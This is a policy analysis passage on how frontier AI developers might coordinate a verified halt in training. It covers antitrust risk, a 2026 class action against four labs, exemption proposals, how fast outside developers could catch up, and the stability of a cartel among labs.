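Cryptography could reduce how much the parties must take on trust. During training, a developer would give the auditor a hash of each saved version of the model and of the code and data that produced it. The auditor would later choose a few stretches of the run at random, and a small cluster that both sides trusted would repeat them to check that each led to the next saved version. The auditor could then check the record without taking the model away. Baker and colleagues want more research on this approach, because a developer might design code or data to pass the spot checks. Repeating a calculation on AI chips also doesn't always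 give exactly the same result.

A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less, because it lets a company convince an auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly without showing the data or the model. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so nobody can yet do this for a frontier training run. Both techniques apply only to work the company has declared, so to rule out a secret run, the auditor would still have to account for the company's chips and talk to its staff.

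## Whether antitrust law permits an agreement

American antitrust law (competition law) is strictest with competitors who agree to hold back their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases over such agreements, and the department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and customers can sue too, and customers who win receive three times what they lost. If inspectors confirmed that four rival developers had all stopped training, their report would assure each company that the others had kept their word, but a customer's lawyer could also use it as evidence that the four had agreed to stop.

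Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats the agreement as the key element of a Section 1 case. Two companies that each stop training because they fear an accident have not broken the law, even if each hoped the other would stop. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the customers had described similar behaviour but no facts suggesting an agreement.

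Competitors can make an agreement under antitrust law without signing anything or meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. They largely did, and the Supreme Court accepted this as proof of a conspiracy, although nobody had shown that the distributors talked to one another.

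### Why safety may not be a defence

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff first shows harm, the defendants then show a benefit, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, are normally illegal per se, which means the court presumes harm and does not consider justifications. The defendants can argue only that they made no agreement or that their agreement was of a different kind.

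The leading case on output is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, had capped the number of football games its members could sell to television. The Supreme Court called restrictions on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of the restraints the Sherman Act was meant to prohibit, and said that courts ordinarily condemn them per se. A joint halt has the same form, because competitors who supply most of the market promise one another that customers will get new models later than they would under competition.

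The Court applied the rule of reason to the NCAA instead of the per se rule, because colleges cannot sell football games without agreeing on some things, such as the size of the field. The NCAA still lost the case.

The Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for restricting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to poor work and endangered the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition in its field was too dangerous. AI developers who defended a joint halt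 on safety grounds would be making much the same argument.

In *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies considering such agreements, the law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would make a naked restraint (an agreement whose only purpose is to limit competition) legal. The firm cites a 1990 case about lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants and refused new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, although better pay might have improved the defence of the poor.

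Courts might still treat AI differently. Felstead suggests that they could be more charitable to a monitored halt triggered by a test result, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the companies. Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule to kinds of arrangement they have little experience with, and this one would be new to them. The companies might even argue, as the NCAA did, that some common limits may be necessary for anyone to have a product to sell, since one developer's accident could lead governments to shut down the whole industry.

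Harm to strangers is probably the weakest of these arguments, since the people who drive over a bridge are not parties to the engineer's contract either. The other arguments would persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but judges applying that rule weigh effects on competition, so lives saved would not count directly. The companies would have to show, for example, that customers buy more AI when they can trust it. They could argue this more easily for a sixty-day halt after a failed test than for a halt with no end date.

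### Which arrangements are riskiest

The next table lists arrangements from lowest to highest antitrust risk. Most rows follow Felstead's analysis. Fixed release dates are near the bottom because they directly limit when competitors can sell.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement | Private talks beforehand about who will stop |
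| Joint safety research | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Exchanging prices or launch plans along the way |
| Common test standards | Rule of reason, probably lawful | A promise not to sell a model that fails, or tests that small firms cannot afford |
| A shared auditor whose findings stop every developer | Uncertain | Leaving the companies or the auditor free to choose when to halt |
| Fixed release dates | Risky even if a court applies the rule of reason | No connection between the date and any safety work |
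| A binding standstill | May be illegal per se | No end date and no test that would lift it |

A joint halt is far more open to antitrust challenge than most cooperation on safety. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of the law may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. He thinks most joint testing and incident sharing would survive a challenge, but that cautious companies may avoid it anyway. Enforcers watch even modest cooperation. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on American developers' joint effort against Chinese copying, except to say that his team monitors such things (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

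Some release arrangements that would reduce racing seem easier to defend in court than others. A neutral body that kept every developer's launch date secret would keep them from exchanging competitive plans, which can itself be a violation, but the developers would still have promised to wait. A 90-day delay that let software makers repair known flaws would be easier to defend than a quarterly release calendar, because the companies could explain how each week of the delay helped customers.

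The FTC can act against a company that invites a competitor to collude, even if the competitor doesn't accept. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors the terms on which he would end a price war. Anthropic's statements that it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same are also public and conditional. An enforcer would have to decide whether they were policy advocacy or an invitation to collude.

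Felstead argues that the features that make a pause work also prove that competitors made an agreement, a problem he calls "the real quagmire." He lists commitment, notice, verification and consequences for cheating. A signed contract shows what the companies promised, notices show that they communicated, inspection reports show that they complied, and a deposit of billions of dollars shows that they meant it. Keeping the terms vague would make the agreement harder to prove, but then nobody could tell whether a company had cheated.

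If the agreement were illegal, its penalties for cheating would also be weaker. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so a developer that cheated on a halt could argue that the whole agreement was void and ask for its deposit back. The Justice Department would probably not prosecute executives over a halt they had announced publicly. But it lets the first cartel member that confesses avoid criminal charges, so a party to a secret agreement that was worried about prosecution would have a reason to report it before the others did.

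### The lawsuit of September 2026

Customers have already sued AI developers over much less than a halt. On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of the leading developers endorsed a slower pace, lawyers filed a proposed class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini want to represent paying users across the country. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

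The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis answered Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace its start to the July statement about competitive pressure. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint's argument, which echoes the engineers' case, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

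According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. This probably weakens their use of the July statement, which asked the government for help. Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition.

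The plaintiffs' best argument is probably that Amodei proposed a common plan to named rivals and three of them accepted within hours, somewhat as the distributors accepted the cinema chain's written proposal in the 1939 case. But those distributors then changed their contracts, whereas Amodei's rivals named no date or limit, and no developer visibly delayed a release that month. The plaintiffs will struggle to show what the companies agreed to, and even more to show that a subscriber has lost anything yet.

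Private conversations could help the plaintiffs more than the public ones. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and Altman hinted that he was talking privately with other AI leaders, according to Business Today. If the case goes far enough, the companies will have to hand over documents about these discussions. Messages about how fast each company planned to train might do them far more harm than messages about testing methods, which would do little.

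SpaceXAI tried to leave the suit and have the claims against it resolved in private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had denied SpaceXAI's request to separate itself. The suit was still only a proposed class action then, and there was no reported ruling on whether the companies had agreed to anything.

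A rough example shows what a halt might cost in damages. Suppose 50 million Americans pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a six-month halt made each subscription worth 10% less. The loss is $2 a month per subscriber for six months, or $600 million, and tripling it gives $1.8 billion. That is about ten days of Anthropic's recent revenue, but each defendant is liable for the whole sum, and business customers could bring larger claims. A judge could also order the companies to drop the agreement, which would end the halt.

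### The dispute over an exemption

In September, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Read literally, the waiver would protect a meeting but not a decision made there to stop training. Within weeks, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

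Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and Lehane likewise saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to discuss safety. Both were talking about safety work, most of which is probably lawful already, and not about a joint delay, so Altman's reply may not contradict Amodei.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as reported in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought new rules would keep challengers out and the exemption would let incumbents stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and said that the president would set AI policy. Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation.

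Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has been investigating OpenAI, said at a hearing on 30 September, "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations." He would rather make developers pay for damage done by agents they designed recklessly, and let prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and built no reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Such a law would give each company its own reason to be careful, but it would do less to ease a company's fear that a more reckless rival will win before any court hears the case.

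Other officials thought an exemption was unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. An exemption did have some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

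### What would protect a halt

The companies have several possible sources of legal protection. The table compares how much each would help against federal enforcers and against everyone else who can sue.

| Protection | Against federal agencies | Against states and customers | Would it cover a joint halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Good while the policy lasts | Weak, though a court may find it persuasive | Only if the agencies said so |
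| Business review letter | Good for the plan described | Weak, for the same reason | Only if the department accepted that plan |
| Existing law on joint research | The rule of reason applies | The rule of reason applies, and damages can be single | No |
| New statutory exemption | Full, within its terms | Full, if Congress includes state law | Only if it covers stopping work as well as sharing information |
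| Legal duty to stop | Full | Full, if federal law imposes the duty | Yes |

Guidance would be the quickest to produce. From 2000 to 2024, joint guidelines from the two federal agencies presumed some collaborations lawful, for instance if the partners held no more than 20% of a market or if at least three independent research efforts could replace theirs. The leading developers would probably meet neither condition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and opened a joint inquiry into new ones in February 2026. Several submissions asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety.

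Woodward points to a 2014 statement in which the agencies said properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical warnings, not output or release dates, so a similar one about AI would help safety researchers far more than developers seeking to halt together. Guidance also doesn't bind customers or states, and a new administration can change it.

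Companies can request a business review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would object. The department can respond quickly. Singh notes in a ProMarket article on AI consortiums that it did so during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it told medical suppliers that it would not challenge their cooperation on protective equipment. But those suppliers were trying to produce more, whereas a halt in AI development would reduce output. The department can still sue after approving a plan, although it rarely has reason to.

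A statute could bind everyone. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, in cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. Ventures that notify the government can also limit their potential damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict what a participant may sell. Felstead proposes an exception for halts tied to specific dangers, provided the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

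Congress could instead copy the full exemption that a 2015 law gave to companies sharing information about cyber threats. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would protect competitors who exchange "information or assistance" to address a frontier model's risks. It would also let the federal agencies ask a court to stop companies from using the exemption to hide anticompetitive conduct. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also argues for a bill to protect collaboration on AI security risks. An exemption worded like the draft would cover the warning that a model had failed a test. It is doubtful that it would cover the other companies' promise to stop, since stopping is not information and not obviously assistance.

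The Defense Production Act of 1950 may protect an agreement to coordinate releases or halt. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020. Nobody has tested whether it could support an agreement to produce less, and the administration would have to be willing to sponsor one.

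A legal duty to stop would remove most of the antitrust problem, but the main federal proposal does not include one. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its sponsors hoped for a hearing in November. A court might impose a duty to stop before Congress does. On 12 November, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The same companies could also face an antitrust suit if they agreed to slow down.

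An agreement permitted in the United States could still be illegal in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. To defend a halt, developers would have to show that safety counts as progress. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research partnerships, but not agreements to limit output or sales. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, so a European objection could be enough to stop an agreement.

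### The fear of a cartel

Critics of an exemption believe the law is working as it should. A halt could be profitable for the companies that join it, because they would keep selling their current models, spend less on training the next ones and face less risk of losing customers to a better product. In the earlier model of defection, an agreement holds only if the companies earn more under it than they would after it collapsed. They might earn more because they avoid a ruinous accident or because customers pay higher prices for worse products, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

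In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of having conspired since the 1950s to delay pollution controls, partly through a joint research programme they had presented as a public service. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could similarly use a safety agreement to avoid competing on safety. The plaintiffs in California make a version of this argument when they say that the proposed slowdown "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

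An agreement could also disadvantage companies left out of it. Gomez of Cohere does not want the leading labs to write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Singh raises this concern about Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies that received exclusive access to Mythos from Anthropic to find and fix flaws in their software. Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike had a tool that other security firms lacked. Singh could find no clear criteria for membership and warns that a court might treat the exclusion as a collective refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se. She adds that the large harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not occur.

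This is a strong argument against a general exemption, and Felstead, who wants a narrow one, accepts much of it. It is weaker against a halt with conditions. Singh herself suggests that a review letter could limit how long members have exclusive access, confine them to security work and keep shared practices from becoming a barrier to newcomers. Mondaq also suggests narrow definitions, tight limits on sensitive information and rules on who may take part. For a halt, the companies could also publish the terms, let an outside body decide when to start and end it, and keep prices out of their discussions.

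Another of Mondaq's safeguards, that each company keep making its own decisions, is hard to reconcile with a binding halt. Keeping membership open also creates a problem. If every serious developer joined, none could complain of being excluded, but customers would have no one else to buy from and the agreement would restrict output across the whole market. The agreement would be easier to defend in court if strong competitors stayed outside it, but that would give them time to catch up.

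## Followers and new entrants outside the agreement

Developers can sustain a halt only until someone outside the agreement is about to overtake them. If the parties stop when they lead the best outsider by G months, and the outsider keeps advancing at v times its usual speed, it catches up after G/v months. A four-month lead lasts four months if the outsider keeps its usual speed (v = 1), and eight months if it slows to half speed (v = 0.5).

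In September 2026 Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" (quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). A four-month lead would allow a one-year halt only if the outsider slowed to a third of its usual speed, and a two-year halt only if it slowed to a sixth. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he acknowledges that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can pace themselves. Lifland wants many years, but even a twelve-month lead over an outsider at half speed would allow only two.

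Pacing would use up the lead more slowly than a standstill. If the leaders advance at u times their usual speed, the outsider draws level after G/(v − u) months. With G = 4, v = 0.5 and u = 0.25, that takes 16 months. The leaders make four months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain 12 extra months. If the outsider doesn't slow down, the leaders gain four extra months, whatever speed they choose.

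The formula leaves out several things. A large training run takes months, so the parties would have to resume before the outsider caught up. If they want to restart while they are still two months ahead, a four-month lead at v = 0.5 allows a halt of four months instead of eight. An outsider can also become dangerous before it catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu), turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

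The formula also treats v as constant and G as a single number, although a follower may match the leaders at coding and trail them at everything else. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leaders had the follower's current capabilities) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier). Published estimates nearly always give the backward-looking gap, but the parties to a halt need the forward-looking one, which has to be forecast.

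### How far behind the outsiders are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in only 5% of statistical resamples. If its actual score must be higher, the estimated lag is six months.

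The average difference in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same data can therefore support estimates of four, six or seven months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer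 of them, and it does not claim that open-weight models will soon match the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The table adds later estimates and shows how long a halt each would allow. The Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI and includes closed models. That gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

| What the estimate compares | Period | Lag in months | Halt at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
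| Open-weight models, general ability, lenient test | January–May 2026 | 4 | 8 months |
| The same, stricter test | January–May 2026 | 6 | 12 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking (AISI) | Models of April and June 2026 | 4–7 | 8–14 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 | 12–14 months |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 | 14 months |
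| Best Chinese models, general ability | Average since 2023 | 7 | 14 months |

The later figures are higher, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened during the year. The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. In May, Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But when the British and American governments' testing institutes jointly examined the model, they found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

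Followers may do better on public tests partly because they train with those tests in mind. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Outside estimates also exclude the leaders' unreleased models. Both problems suggest the true lead is longer than four months. A prudent negotiator might plan on six or seven months but prepare for a shorter lead.

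Among the leaders, the gaps are much shorter. GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. They stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. The count ends before GPT-6 Astra and the other launches of that autumn, so it is probably too low now.

It also overstates how often one company overtook another. The lead passed to a new model five times between December 2024 and August 2025, but to a different company only twice, from OpenAI to Google and back. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Even so, a leading developer that stopped alone could expect a rival to overtake it within a few months.

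### What keeps a follower moving

A follower's speed during a halt would depend first on its chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A halt among the leaders would take no chips away from followers and might give them access to more, since leaders with idle machines would buy fewer new ones and might rent out some of their own. Export controls limit this access for Chinese firms, but not for Meta or a well-funded American start-up.

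Distillation is probably the most useful shortcut for a developer with few chips. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of several, but less than ten. Training on about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) can be enough, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The method works less well on small models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics test. Of the smaller models trained on its outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

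It is hard to prove that a particular model was distilled. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment. Z.ai says every gain in GLM-5.3 came from further training of the same base model, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). So a follower can make real progress for a while without a new large pre-training run.

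Followers also learn from published methods, and sometimes just from seeing that something is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own within months, some using several times less computing power. During a halt, followers could still use the methods they already knew, but they would see fewer new ones to copy.

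Researchers take methods with them when they change employers, but they move in both directions, and Epoch AI doubts that this helps followers much more than leaders. High pay also helps the leaders keep people. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But a halt would give researchers a new reason to leave, because those who wanted to train larger models could do so only outside the agreement. Investors would also have a good reason to fund a start-up that had not signed it.

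The computing needed to train a model of a given ability would probably keep falling too. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high less than six months later. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing would need about two years to match their last model through efficiency alone. If distillation first cuts the computing it needs to a quarter, it would need about ten months. These figures assume that efficiency keeps improving at the old rate, which it might not, because the leaders can run the most experiments and have made many of the important discoveries.

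v would therefore probably fall as the follower got closer. Copying can bring it level with the leaders' last released model, but to get any further it has to make its own discoveries. No leading group has ever stopped for long enough to show how much slower that would be, so v = 0.5 is only an assumption.

### Stopping releases or stopping training

A halt on releases and a halt on training would affect followers differently. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, argues that every Western advance gives Chinese developers a new "teacher" to distill from. Leaders that stopped training but released their finished models would still supply one more teacher, while a halt on releases would keep their newest models out of followers' reach.

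Suppose the leaders' internal models are three months ahead of their products, and the best outsider is four months behind those products and moves at half speed.

| | Halt on releases only | Halt on training only |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider matches the products on sale at the start | After 8 months | After 8 months |
| Leaders' internal lead over those products by then | 11 months | 3 months |
| Outsider matches the leaders' internal models | Not while the leaders keep training | After 14 months |
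| Extra time to study a model before building a stronger one | None | Up to 14 months |

A halt on releases protects the leaders' position in research but not their sales, since customers could switch to the outsider once its products were as good. A halt on training gives safety researchers the time Amodei wants, but uses up the lead. If the leaders released their finished models during that halt and the outsider sped up to v = 0.7 by distilling them, it would catch up after 10 months instead of 14. The parties could keep most of the 14 months by halting both training and releases, but they would then have nothing new to sell.

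### How many developers would have to sign

Economists ask two questions about a cartel, which Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues formalised in 1983. A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. If m(k) is what a member gets when k firms belong, and o(k) is what an outsider gets, the two conditions are

m(k) ≥ o(k − 1) and o(k) ≥ m(k + 1).

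Firms outside a cartel often do better than its members, because they benefit from the high prices without having to limit their own output. A standstill among AI developers has the same weakness, because if it lowers the risk of a disaster, everyone benefits, but only the members have to hold back their work.

Real developers are not identical, and how much a member matters depends on how far it is behind the leader. The next table uses the scores Epoch AI had published by the end of May 2026 and converts the gaps between them into months, at a rate of 14 points a year.

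| Developer | Model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8.1 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of the first four could easily be different. The example assumes that SpaceXAI is level with Meta and that neither Mistral nor DeepSeek is ahead of Moonshot.

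If only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stop, Meta catches up in less than four months, because it has plenty of computing power and little reason to slow down. If Meta and SpaceXAI also sign, Moonshot becomes the most advanced developer outside the agreement, and the halt can last from 6.6 months (v = 1) to 13 months (v = 0.5). A ten-developer agreement could add Mistral, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. If the most advanced developer still outside were a year behind, the halt could last one to two years, about as long as Amodei wants.

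Members also have to want to stay in the agreement. Suppose each month of the halt is worth 10 to every developer, inside or outside the agreement, because it makes a disaster less likely. A member loses 4 by waiting, which leaves 6. An outsider gets the full 10 plus 2 from new customers, for a total of 12. A member then stays only if leaving would shorten the halt by at least half. If v is the same for every outsider, the outcome depends only on the lags.

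| Agreement | Member considering leaving | How much its departure shortens the halt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | Anthropic | 25% | Leaves |
| Five developers | Google | 65% | Stays |
| Five developers | Meta | 45% | Leaves |
| Ten developers | Meta | 70% | Stays |
| Ten developers | Moonshot | 45% | Leaves |
| Ten developers | Z.ai | 33% | Leaves |

A developer close to the leader has more reason to stay, because the halt would soon end without it. A developer far behind can leave and still get most of the benefit. If each member lost 3 from waiting instead of 4, a member would stay if its departure shortened the halt by at least about 42%. Meta would then stay in the five-member deal. Z.ai would still leave the ten-member deal, which would reduce the benefit of staying for Alibaba and Moonshot, so they would leave too. Moonshot would also do better outside the five-member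 deal than in it. So in this example the five American developers form a stable group, and their halt lasts about 7 to 13 months.

The payoffs are invented, and the model leaves out the advantage of leading when the halt ends, which would make leaving more tempting for everyone. It also assumes that all the developers see the same danger, but the halt may be worth much less than 10 a month to Meta. Mistral has at least signed the Paris call. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba probably could not join a halt without their government's approval.

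Even an agreement signed by ten developers would not cover companies that don't exist yet. A new entrant can build on the best open-weight model, so the quality of that model partly determines how quickly it can replace a signatory. Amodei already writes of "a sizable number of actors" who can build powerful AI.

### What the parties could do about outsiders

Open membership would let any developer join on the same terms, which would answer some of the complaints about a cartel, but it wouldn't give followers a reason to join. The parties could offer incentives, such as shared safety research, cheap computing for permitted work, or a share of revenue during the halt. Access to the parties' best models would be attractive but risky, because a follower could distill the models and then leave.

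An assurance contract, which binds nobody until every listed developer has signed, might help more, especially if the halt also ended when any member left. In the example, Meta gains nothing by joining the first three alone, because SpaceXAI is just as close behind and would still be outside, but both could gain if they joined together. The contract would also remove the benefit of leaving, because the other members would no longer be halted. However, any single developer could block or end the halt. The remaining members might also prefer to continue the halt after a small one left, and a follower that expected this would not believe the threat to end it.

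Chip makers and cloud companies could restrict developers outside the agreement by refusing to supply them with large training clusters. A few suppliers would matter most, including Google, which controls more AI computing power than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But suppliers would lose sales, and a joint refusal to deal could break antitrust law. Refusing supply also wouldn't affect chips that followers already own, and Chinese developers can smuggle chips or buy domestic ones.

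The limits would have to be strict to work. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could do that in about 17 days. Suppliers would therefore have to watch many medium-sized customers, some of whom would be doing climate research or serving chatbots. Limits through suppliers would be better at stopping an outsider from going far beyond the frontier than from catching up.

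Shorter halts use up less of the lead. At v = 0.5, a two-month halt shortens it by one month. Three such halts would give the parties six months in total and leave a four-month leader one month ahead, unless it rebuilt its lead between halts. It might do so if followers trail mainly because copying takes time. The average open-weight lag was about three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, which suggests that followers might fall back to their usual distance once the leaders resumed. A follower that had learned to do without the leaders' models would not fall back in this way.

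The parties could also measure outsiders' progress before renewing each halt, and resume if any outsider came within two months of them. They would have to rely on the models that outsiders released, so a follower could keep its best model private until it was ready to overtake them.

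## Rival states and governments' power to order a halt

Any agreement among AI companies depends on governments. A government can forbid the agreement, as American antitrust enforcers might. It can make a halt compulsory, which would bind companies that never signed. It can also pay for a rival that ignores the agreement. If the five leading American developers stopped and the Pentagon supplied a sixth with money and chips, the five would probably soon start again. The Pentagon already wants more AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command in September to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. American companies likewise have little reason to wait if the Chinese government is helping Chinese developers catch up.

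### What the two governments have said

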